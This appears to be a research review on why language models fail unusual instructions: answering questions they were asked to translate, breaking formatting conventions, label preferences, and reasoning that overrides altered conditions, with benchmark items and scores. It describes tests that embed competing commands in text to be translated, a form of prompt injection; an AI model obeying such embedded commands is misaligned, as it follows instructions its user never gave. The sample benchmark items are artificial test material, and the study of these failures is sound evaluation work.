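Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested this with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. They had six families of models, including GPT-3, InstructGPT and Llama 2, translate the questions between English and four other languages. Each question appeared once alone and once with a command to answer it, which competed with the user's instruction to translate.

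BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality, can score an output that answers a question higher than a good translation of the question. It counts the short sequences of words that an output shares with a reference translation. In one example, the reference was a question about which movies are "still banned in Australia for being offensive". A good translation used "films" instead of "movies" and "offensiveness" instead of "being offensive", and it scored 23. An output that answered the question, saying that no movies "are banned in Australia for being offensive", scored 39. An answer tends to reuse the question's words in the same order, which raises its score, while a good translation loses points for each synonym.

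Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, but this count can't distinguish a translated question from a copied one. Without a worked example, Llama 2 base models often just repeated the English question. The copying showed up in the BLEU scores, which were below 10.

Larger models generally did better on questions alone. With the competing command, GPT-3 and InstructGPT translations from English into German or French improved with size at first, then became much worse at the largest size. Two later OpenAI models of the same size did not show this drop. Llama 2 chat models first got worse and then better as they grew. Size alone doesn't explain these results, and Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on code or on instructions helped the later models.

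Models also answered English questions more often than questions in other languages. Even without a competing command, 71 to 75% of translations from English passed the question-mark test, compared with 90 to 93% of translations into English. Sun and Miceli-Barone think a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model handles best. That is plausible, but the averages for translation from English also include two families of models, T5 and FLAN-T5, that they did not test in the other direction.

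### Dedicated translation systems and newer models

Later in 2024, Miceli-Barone and Sun ran the same kind of test on every system entered in the annual WMT translation competition, in every language pair (*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*). The entries included both language models and dedicated translation systems, so the two could be compared. GPT-4 classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

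When the text contained one competing command, general-purpose language models answered the question instead of translating it in 46% of cases. Language models tuned specifically for translation did so in 26%, systems with other architectures in 22%, and commercial online services in 14%. The systems with other architectures also translated poorly when there was no command, so their 22% is less impressive than it looks. Tuning a language model on translation made it more likely to keep translating, perhaps because the training gave it a strong, narrow prior for translating whatever it receives, which was useful here.

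Questions without a competing command caused few problems in this test. General-purpose models saw four demonstrations before each question, and 98% of their outputs ended with a question mark. GPT-4 classed 6% of their outputs as answers, but the rate was almost the same for every type of system, including the online services, so some of these classifications are probably wrong.

In the most recent large comparison, from November 2025, Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues (2025, *Command A Translate*) gave each system the English questions with a competing command and told it to translate and do nothing else. Averaged over the target languages, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet each failed the question-mark test on 0.2% of questions, Google Translate on 0.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1.8%, DeepSeek V3 on 29.5% and Mistral Medium 3.1 on 35.5%. The three best general models used reasoning and the two worst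 did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

The averages also hide large differences between target languages. DeepSeek V3 failed on 97% of questions when translating into German and on 0.2% when translating into Arabic. The English questions and the competing command were the same in both cases, so the model's failure to translate depended heavily on the target language, which should have been irrelevant.

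Small models asked to translate a question still sometimes answer it instead. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested Gemma 3 models on varied English texts and counted critical failures, meaning output in the wrong language or no translation at all. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter models failed on fewer than 0.6% of outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model failed on 2.4 to 7.5%, depending on the language, and on up to 45.5% when the prompt also described the audience and tone. Most of these failures were output in the wrong language, but the other kinds included answering a question instead of translating it. The prompt that *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) uses to translate exam questions into Dutch guards against this by ending with an instruction not to answer the last question.

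### Questions with no competing command

A competing command makes these results harder to interpret, because a model that answers the embedded question may simply be obeying that command. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used no such command in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*. They asked six models to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text that was itself a question or a request. The prompts labeled the instruction and the input separately. Each of the 20 combinations of instruction and input type had 100 examples, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had processed the text as asked.

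| Text to be processed | Share processed as asked |
|---|---|
| Passage followed by a question about it | 5% |
| Multiple-choice question that tests for social bias | 21% |
| Multiple-choice science question | 49% |
| Request for computer code | 61% |
| Mathematics problem | 74% |

When the text was a passage with a question at the end, models nearly always answered the question. Hwang and colleagues read the failed outputs and confirmed this for most of them. Most outputs were also under 200 tokens, too short to be translations or rewrites of passages that ran to several hundred. The stronger models were no better. When asked to translate these passages, GPT-3.5 did so 41% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 14% and GPT-4o 7%.

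These rates are far worse than those for the WMT questions without a command, but the prompts differed. The WMT prompts gave general-purpose models four demonstrations of translated text, and each input was a single short question. Hwang and colleagues gave no demonstrations, and their inputs were passages followed by a question, the standard layout of a reading test. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

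### Familiar form or mistaken instruction

Changing a prompt's grammar or chat template while keeping the request the same changes the response, so in the earlier notation, form affects P(t | x), the weight that the input gives to each task. Embedded questions raise a further problem because the notation assumes that the model has already separated the instruction i from the input x. A question inside a text to be translated is part of the input, but it could serve as an instruction if it stood alone.

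A model might therefore answer the question for two reasons. It may have a task prior that strongly links a passage followed by a question with a reading test. Or it may treat the question as the user's request, and so follow an instruction that the user never gave. A chat template doesn't prevent this mistake, because its markers show who wrote each message, and users normally put the instruction and the text to be translated in the same message. Hwang and colleagues also distinguish this problem from a conflict between real instructions. Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 to settle such conflicts by ranking instructions by privilege, but a ranking doesn't help if the model mistakes part of the text to be translated for an instruction.

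The results in the table suggest that familiar layouts are at least part of the cause. Models processed 61% of the code requests as asked but only 5% of the passages with questions, even though a command to write a certain function looks more like an instruction than a question about a story does. If models acted on whatever looked most like an instruction, the code requests should have misled them most. The passages were much longer, which makes this comparison uneven, but length can't explain why models did so much worse on bias questions than on mathematics problems of roughly the same length.

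Hwang and colleagues found that longer passages made the failure more common. GPT-4o translated 31% of passages of about 360 tokens, but only 2% of passages of about 3,000. The researchers suggest that the growing distance between the instruction and the question is responsible. A test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct counts against this explanation, because the model translated only 8% of the passages even when the instruction came after the text, right next to the question.

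Moving the instruction to the end cut success on code requests from 82% to 8%. The request for code then came first, where an instruction would normally be, and the model usually failed to translate it. It seems to have treated this request as its instruction. Its failures on reading questions more likely came from a strong habit of answering them. A direct warning to treat any question in the input as plain text raised success only to 13%, from a baseline that Hwang and colleagues report as 0% in one table and 9% in another. The warning should have helped much more if the problem had only been identifying the instruction.

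## Instructions that break the usual conventions of a good answer

Most requests don't specify the form of the answer. Someone who asks for advice on getting fit doesn't usually say whether to number the points, and someone who asks for a program may not say whether to comment the code. Tuned models learn these choices from their training responses, much as they learn to pick the correct answer to a four-option multiple-choice question.

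The people who write training responses usually follow guidelines. *Inverse IFEval*, a benchmark built by researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese universities, draws on the team's own experience of this work. The team observed that annotators aim for an ideal format, in which answers are correct and easy to read, advice comes in bullet points or separate paragraphs, and code has full comments and meaningful variable names. The training prompts also rarely contain errors or change the instructions partway through.

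If almost every request for advice gets a bulleted response, an instruction to avoid bullets is atypical, even though it may be an ordinary thing to want. For example, someone pasting the advice into an email may well prefer a plain paragraph.

Graders can reinforce a preferred style during preference training. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at several stages of training. Preference training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests, from 12.4 to 33.5. Its score on IFBench, the paper's test of exact constraints, rose only from 20.7 to 25.5. Further training that rewarded the model for meeting checkable constraints raised its IFBench score to 44.6 but lowered its AlpacaEval score to 21.3. Pleasing a grader can therefore conflict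 with following exact instructions. However, the scores don't isolate the effect of bullets or any other feature of style. Some answers may also have become worse, because models trained this way tended to put the constraint ahead of the task.

A model also has more chances to show a habit of style than a habit of choosing a letter. To write ten tips in one paragraph, it has to avoid starting a new line after each of the first nine. If the chance of a new line is 5% each time, the whole answer complies with a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so a strict test would fail the model more than a third of the time.

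### Turning conventions into a test

*Inverse IFEval* has 1,012 items, half in Chinese and half in English. The team listed conventions they found in widely used tuning datasets and inverted them to get eight types of request.

| Type | Usual convention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Questions have a correct answer | Two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day. How many do they make in 20 days: 1516, 1517, 1518 or 1519? |
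| Intentional textual flaws | Text has no mistakes | Explain traffic lights in three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. |
| Code without comments | Code has comments | Write a command that exports a database, with no comments. |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Advice comes in lists or paragraphs | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. |
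| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answers are correct | Answer five easy questions, but get only one right. |
| Instructional induction | Familiar problems need a familiar method | Two people run to the end of a 400-meter path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Instructions stay the same | Ask about gemstones, withdraw the question, and ask how many sides a triangle has. |
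| Counterfactual answering | Passages are accurate | According to a passage that credits H. G. Wells, who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*? |

The workshops make 1,520 televisions, so the model should point out that no option is correct.

Specialists wrote the first questions for each type, and reviewers had to approve each one unanimously. Language models then generated 20 candidate questions for each combination of type and subject. Automatic filters removed unsuitable candidates, and experts checked the rest for clarity and wrote scoring criteria. The final questions cover 23 subjects.

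The types test different things. The items on typos, comments, formatting and wrong answers contain explicit instructions to break a convention. Question correction includes no unusual instruction, so the model has to detect the fault by itself. Counterfactual answering uses a passage that contradicts a remembered fact. The running problem comes closest to a pure test of a task prior, because the two speeds make it look as if it needs a calculation.

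The team compares the requests to IQ test questions, which people don't meet in daily life but which may still measure a general ability. The team doesn't claim that the requests are useful in practice, though some have obvious uses, such as those for code without comments or answers that stick to a supplied text.

A language model scores each response against the item's criteria. The first judge agreed with scores verified by human experts on 88% of a validation set. Agreement rose to 98% after the team chose the most accurate judge for each type, varied whether it saw the original question, and gave it fuller instructions with examples. They don't describe checking the final setup on a separate set of responses, so 98% may be slightly too high, but judging errors of a few percent can't explain differences of tens of points between models.

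### Scores by type

OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, at its high setting, led the 22 models with 75.7 in English and 76.5 in Chinese. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model came last with 30.4 and 31.4. The table gives English scores for four models.

| Type | o3-high | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 56.7 | 65.9 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
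| Textual flaws | 88.4 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | 82.9 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Formatting | 68.4 | 71.7 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Incorrect answers | 78.9 | 32.6 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | 70.6 | 63.2 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn modification | 84.6 | 77.8 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | 82.1 | 75.9 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | 75.7 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

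The rows for code and formatting may be swapped. The overall scores add up only if the code score covers 41 items and the formatting score 99, but the dataset description gives 99 code items and 41 formatting items per language. Computer science makes up a fifth of the dataset, or about 102 items per language, so the description is probably right and the scores are mislabeled. In that case, the Qwen3 instruct model scored 85.4 on formatting and 21.7 on code without comments.

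Another doubtful figure is DeepSeek-V3.1's English score of 0 on deliberately incorrect answers in the September 2025 version of *Inverse IFEval*. The later conference version gives 28.7, close to the model's 26.2 in Chinese, but leaves the overall score at 34.4, which is correct only if the score for this type is 0. With 28.7, the overall score would be 39.7. The 0 was probably a mistake, though DeepSeek-V3.1 did poorly on this type either way.

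Unlike the paired tests described earlier, these scores don't directly measure how often a model gives the right answer when asked for a wrong one. Each item asks for an exact number of right answers, so a model that got every question wrong would also break the instruction.

Wording may have mattered too. One English prompt says "you can only get 5 of them correct", which a reader could take as a prediction rather than an instruction. On this type of prompt, Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 78.9 and 95.3, and o3-high scored 78.9 and 88.2. The team suggests that Qwen3 and another model did better in Chinese overall because Chinese developers built them. That would not explain the higher Chinese scores of Claude 4 Sonnet and o3-high, so the English wording is probably part of the cause.

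### Thinking and instruct versions

Qwen3-235B Thinking, which reasons before it answers, beat the instruct version by 13.9 points in English. Almost the entire gap comes from two of the eight instruction types, those asking for incorrect answers and those labeled formatting. Gains and losses on the other six nearly cancel out. In Chinese, the thinking version led by 27.3 points, 70.6 to 43.3.

The instruct version did better on question correction, scoring 34.8 against 5.9. There are only 45 such items in each language, but the same reversal occurs in Chinese (45.2 against 17.0) and in the 30-billion-parameter pair (27.0 against 11.1 in English). One possible cause is reinforcement learning on questions that always have a correct answer, which could teach a model to pick one of the options regardless of its reasoning.

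Claude 4 Opus did this on a question about the weight of an empty cup. It calculated 75 grams, found that 75 was not among the options, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, though, since o3-high and GPT-OSS-120B also reason and had two of the better scores on this type.

The names of the Qwen3 models suggest that they are separately tuned versions, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. A test on one of ByteDance's Doubao models is better controlled because it used the same model with reasoning on, off, or left to the model to decide. The model scored best with reasoning on in both languages. In Chinese, letting the model decide led to a lower score than turning reasoning off.

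### Does annotation explain the failures?

*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia", models' tendency to keep to the patterns of their supervised tuning. The team's experience with annotation makes this plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The paper doesn't compare any tuned model with its base model or report how often training responses used lists or comments. It takes the instruct models' low scores as evidence that the benchmark works as intended, but the thinking models were tuned too.

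Published text is also mostly correct and properly spelled, so pretraining could favor some of the same conventions. Later stages of training could too. When asked for deliberately incorrect answers in English, o3-mini scored 93.9 and o4-mini 56.3, although both are OpenAI reasoning models. A general convention that answers should be correct doesn't explain such a large gap.

The benchmark has no standard instruction to pair with each atypical one, so a low score can also reflect inability. When Claude 4 Opus was told to put three typos in the third sentence about traffic lights, it put in four. It could misspell words on request, but it miscounted. In another item, it had to add the letter b to every word of an answer and turned "unify" into "unifytb". Asking for three adjectives instead of three typos, or for some other harmless change to each word, would show how much of the difficulty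 comes from counting and spelling.

Other errors look more like habit. Claude 4 Opus was asked for the weight of a car. The prompt gave the weight as 1,500 kilograms, along with a lot of data about the car's motion, but the model ignored that figure and calculated a weight of 91 kilograms. GPT-OSS-120B, told to describe 23 high-protein foods without "bullet point format", wrote a numbered list. The team counted this as a failure, though a numbered list arguably isn't in bullet point format.

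Sampling offers some evidence that models can do what the items require. The team drew 32 responses per item from each of five models and kept the best one. Four of the models scored close to 90 or above. This would fit a strong prior that doesn't determine every response, but picking the best of 32 also gives the judge 32 chances to pass a bad answer. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of bad answers, independently each time, it would pass at least one of 32 bad answers 48% of the time.

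### Constraints that models have practiced

Many tuned models do very well on ordinary tests of instruction following. One such test, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check (*LIFT*, 2026). The 25 constraint types include rules about length, lists, capitalization and the data format JSON (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026). Some of these rules also break conventions, since people rarely want an answer in capital letters. Yet Pyatkin and colleagues note that many leading models score above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

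Training is one explanation, since many developers create data for this kind of instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B that describes combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraint types. An unusual request is no longer atypical for a model once enough training examples contain it.

To test whether the skill carries over, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of early 2025, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The comparison alone can't establish this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints, and keeping a ratio of sentence types may be harder than writing in capitals even for a model that has practiced neither.

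A further experiment avoids much of this problem. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the same constraint types as the test but with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range, while models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did about as well as the latter or better. Some of the skill therefore depended on the particular values in training, even within one type of constraint.

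Good results on IFEval also don't guarantee good results on unconventional requests. Among 15 models, Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but 13th on *Inverse IFEval* in a chart in the paper, or 15th in its text. The two benchmarks use different prompts and scoring, so the drop can't be attributed to the unconventional instructions alone.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

A simpler test changes only the labels of multiple-choice options. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 tuned models the four-option questions from MMLU, with the options labeled with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. The prompt told the models to respond with only the label. Average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

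Phi-3 14B scored 63.6% with number labels and 0% with letter labels. The low score for letters is surprising because exam questions usually have lettered options, so a prior learned from them should make letters the easiest labels. Changing the labels can't have removed the model's knowledge of the subjects.

Lim and Lim accepted only an exact match, so "B." or "B. Kidney" would count as wrong even if B was correct. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with up to ten options, 98.8% of answers consisted of a permitted label when the options were numbered, compared with 51.2% for letters and 44.1% for Roman numerals. Many models answered with a number when told to use a letter or Roman numeral. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, 13 models gave more than 80% acceptable answers, up from 7. The models seem to favor numbers, but their accuracy under the exact-match rule also depends on their knowledge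 and punctuation.

In another version, Lim and Lim left the options blank but kept their labels. A model that obeyed the instruction and picked any label would be right about 25% of the time. Average accuracy was 23.3% with numbers, 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. A reply pointing out that the options were missing would have counted as a failure, although it might be the most helpful answer.

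Three demonstrations didn't significantly improve accuracy on average, but some individual effects were large. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a permitted letter in 15% of its answers without demonstrations and 79% with them. The model was evidently able to use letters, but the instruction alone was too weak to make it do so.

Lim and Lim compared tuned models with their base versions, which *Inverse IFEval* did not do. Across five pairs, each tested with and without demonstrations, tuning raised average accuracy in 9 of 10 comparisons but narrowed the differences between label styles in only 5. They conclude that the preference for certain labels starts in pretraining and that tuning does not remove it. The evidence supports this for some of the models, but five pairs is a small sample, and compressing the models to 4-bit precision to save memory may have affected the results.

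### Presentation in longer tasks

The most recent evidence comes from *MultiVerse* (November 2026), which tested twelve models as agents on tasks across 35 simulated services, such as email, calendars and online payments. Its checks on the added instructions about behavior fall into nine categories.

On average, agents most often broke instructions about the content and presentation of their messages, when to ask for clarification, and procedures such as avoiding redundant steps. The rate for procedures is less certain because that category has only 16 checks, compared with 214 for content and presentation. Models differed a lot. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke only 3.8% of the instructions about its responses, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in all nine categories.

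In one task, an agent had to find an album, send its link to a group planning a party, and then confirm in a single sentence that it had finished, without summarizing its actions. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, found the right album and followed both instructions about the layout of the group message, but its final reply recounted how it had found the album, matched it on the music service and sent the link. On the same task, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only the confirmation.

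Assistants often finish by summarizing completed work, so GLM 5.2's reply looks like a habit. Overload seems less likely here, because the task had only three such instructions and took five tool calls. Many other tasks are more demanding, with up to ten instructions and a median of 17 tool calls in the reference solution. The final message also comes after all of these steps, so an agent may lose track of an instruction about it for reasons unrelated to convention.

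*MultiVerse*'s design can't separate these explanations across the whole benchmark, because adding instructions until a reference model fails could select for unusual requests, long lists of instructions, or both. Small changes to the album task would help tell them apart. If GLM 5.2 still wrote a summary when the instruction to omit it was the only one, overload would be an unlikely cause. If it also failed to write a summary when told to include one, habit would be an unlikely cause.

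## Whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model leave its habits

Many recent models can write a long series of steps before they answer. These steps could help a model follow an atypical instruction, because it predicts the answer from them as well as from the prompt. A model told to answer the photosynthesis question incorrectly might first write that B is correct, that the user wants a wrong option, and that A is wrong. After that, A is the most likely answer, even if the four-option layout made B more likely at the start.

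With r for the reasoning text, the probability of a response becomes

P(y | x, i) = Σᵣ P(r | x, i) P(y | x, i, r)

The sum runs over every reasoning text r the model might write. Reasoning helps if the likely texts address the instruction and the answer then agrees with them. But the model produces r from the same prompt, so a familiar prompt can also lead to a familiar line of reasoning. Training may strengthen this tendency, because reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards steps that end in the standard answer, and the problems rarely contain a condition that makes the standard method wrong.

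Reasoning helped in some of the earlier results. It raised compliance in both models on which Camassa and Shiller tried it, and the thinking versions of Qwen3 beat the instruct versions overall on *Inverse IFEval*. *Phantom Recall* (2025) tested eleven models on well-known puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models solved nearly all the originals but far fewer of the altered puzzles. Prompts that called for thinking or a structured answer reliably helped, but a gap remained.

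The habit is still strong in recent models when they answer without extended reasoning. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on copies with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the copy he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the copies, while 100 human participants got 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on the copies, the models had looked for a trick. The question "How is this possible?" suggests one, but the human participants read the same question and still did better on the copies.

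### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, studied how models behave when they reason at length. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 altered problems: 34 from AIME (an American mathematics competition), 50 from the hardest level of the MATH500 benchmark, and 80 based on ten well-known puzzles.

In the original version of one of the puzzles, a pair of rabbits breeds every month, its offspring do the same, and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs never changes. A model without long reasoning gave this answer, but a reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

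Jang and colleagues measured how much a model reverts to the original solution. They split its reasoning into paragraphs and used embeddings to compare each one with the solutions to the original and altered problems. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. If 12 of 20 paragraphs about the infertile rabbits are closer to the Fibonacci solution, the ratio is 0.6. Accuracy hardly varied while the ratio was below about 0.4, but fell sharply above that. When the final answer was wrong, later parts of the reasoning tended to be more contaminated than earlier ones. The measure is rough, since a paragraph explaining why the Fibonacci method doesn't apply would also resemble the Fibonacci solution.

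A second measure separates misreading a condition from abandoning it. A language model looks at the first 15 paragraphs and judges whether the reasoning has taken in the altered condition. The score, called p-pass@1, is then

(correct runs that took in the condition) / (all runs that took in the condition)

If a model takes in the condition in 12 of 16 runs and answers 6 of those 12 correctly, it scores 50%.

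On the altered AIME problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.1 ± 7.8 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer, scored 49.2 ± 6.8. The 9.9-point difference is slightly smaller than its margin of error, which is a little over 10 points if the reported margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent. Counting all runs, the scores are closer, at 45.8% for Qwen2.5 and 42.5% for QwQ. On the puzzles, also counting all runs, QwQ led by 38.4% to 30.2%.

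This pair is therefore weak evidence that reasoning does harm. Models whose thinking mode can be switched on and off allow a closer comparison. The table gives p-pass@1 with thinking off and then on.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1 / 33.3 | 50.5 / 34.6 | 74.3 / 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 / 24.1 | 55.5 / 27.5 | 74.2 / 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 / 50.5 | 56.6 / 56.4 | 70.1 / 69.4 |
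| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 / 57.0 | 41.5 / 40.4 | 80.0 / 65.9 |

Both Qwen3 models did much worse with thinking on, and the drop of about 36 points on the puzzles far exceeds the margins of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did clearly worse only on the puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change on any of the three sets. So the harm depends heavily on how a developer trained the model to think. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, even with thinking off, so the table compares short reasoning with long reasoning and has no condition without reasoning.

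On the puzzles, thinking raised the share of Qwen3-32B runs that registered the altered condition from 84% to 96%. But the model was less likely to act on the condition, as the share of those runs with a correct answer fell by almost half. On the altered AIME problems, thinking also lowered the share of runs that registered the condition.

The mathematics scores should be read with caution, because three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have faulty answer keys. One key accepts x = −1 as a solution to (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, although the fraction is undefined there. Another problem asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), using each digit from 1 to 9 once, with six consecutive digits in the numerator. The key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) is 1/84. A third asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. A careful solver loses points on problems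 like these. The sample puzzles are safer. One asks for three gallons of water, which the solver can measure by filling the three-gallon jug provided.

### Three ways to lose a condition, and some hints

Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three patterns. In "interpretation overload", a model keeps reinterpreting a clear condition, as in the rabbit example. In "input distrust", it treats the question as containing a typo or translation error. For example, one prompt stated that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated the statement as a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", a model uses only some of the conditions, typically the last or most prominent ones.

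Suspecting a typo is reasonable, since people make them, so Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the question had no typographical errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. They tried three versions of this hint, one for each pattern. The model's score rose from 33.3 to between 38.2 and 45.3 on the altered AIME problems, and from 34.6 to between 37.8 and 46.9 on the altered MATH500 problems. The best hint added about 12 points on both sets without lowering scores on the original problems. Even so, Qwen3-32B answered wrongly in more than half of the runs in which it had taken in the condition.

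Forcing an early answer had a larger effect. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy over all runs rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on altered AIME but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original. Many of the alterations make a problem far easier, so a short solution is enough. Long reasoning doesn't lead every model back to the familiar solution, though, since the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on altered MATH500 rose from 39.1 at low reasoning effort to 53.5 at high effort.

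### Constraints lost before the answer

Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions that have nothing to do with the solution, such as a word limit. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly and then again after a prompt to reason step by step. They tested the models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another. Reasoning lowered the score by an average of 5.6 points across the 13 models in their main IFEval results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and only Mixtral improved. On ComplexBench, every model scored lower with reasoning.

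The largest drops in score came from ordinary models prompted to reason. Models trained to reason lost less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval with thinking and 90.6% without. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

Li and colleagues read the outputs to see what reasoning had changed. It helped models produce valid JSON or use a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when a model concentrated on the content and exceeded a word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language. The added explanations look like an ordinary assistant habit that reasoning made more common.

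Reasoning about a finished draft worked better in the stronger models. When Li and colleagues had models evaluate and revise their own answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score rose slightly, from 86.5% when answering directly to 87.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 63.6% to 74.3%. The smallest Llama model's score fell from 49.0% to 34.9%.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, also studied training. They built a benchmark, MathIF, by attaching one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 18,000 long solutions written by QwQ-32B. Its average mathematics score rose from 13.6 to 23.1, but the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning without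 those solutions lowered the share less, to 10.5%. This is direct evidence that reasoning training can weaken instruction following, although the model's share was already low before the training.

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer, so they tested repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all constraints rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. In Tong and colleagues' theory, repeating an instruction adds no evidence about the task. The gain from repetition therefore suggests that the model had lost track of the constraint, which is a different failure from having a strong prior for some other task.

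Step-by-step reasoning can change which prompts a model passes much more than it changes the overall pass rate. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts passed by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Performance improved by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting or coordinating its parts, but fell by 8.5 points on constraints on exact form, where one stray punctuation mark means failure.

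Senthil Kumar defined these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some contrast between them was bound to appear. Four Hunyuan models from Tencent provide a better test, because the groups were already fixed. In all four, scores on planning constraints rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points and scores on exact-form constraints fell by 5.3 to 9.6. Part of the drop comes from length, since a longer answer has more places to break a constraint. Among pairs of Qwen3 answers of similar length, the exact-form drop shrank to about 2 points.

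A model could write about a rule in its reasoning and still break it. For planning constraints, success had almost no correlation with how relevant Qwen3's reasoning was to the rule (r ≈ 0.02).

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user can also ask for reasoning in a certain form, for example in French or without commas. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one such instruction. The models followed the instruction 15.6% of the time when it applied to their reasoning and 57.3% when it applied to the visible answer. None ever reasoned in capital letters or in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of its visible answers when asked to. But DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

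Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, since reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and developers pay little attention to how the reasoning looks. Telling the models that they had broken the instruction and letting them retry raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points. Part of this gain came from second attempts that were shorter and happened to meet the word limit.

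A later experiment shows that inability explains little of models' failure to follow instructions about their reasoning. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-32B reason until it first broke the instruction, replaced the words that broke it, usually a token or two, and let it continue. They then trained the model mainly on the replacements. Compliance on the ReasonIF test rose from 13% to 97%, while accuracy on the questions went from 96% to 95%.

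The new skill carried over only partly to types of reasoning instruction that were absent from training, where compliance rose from 2% to 34%. A version trained on a fixed set of corrections reached 87% on the familiar types and 68% on the new ones. Correcting the model's latest mistakes as training went on gave the best results on familiar types but weaker results than the fixed set on new ones.

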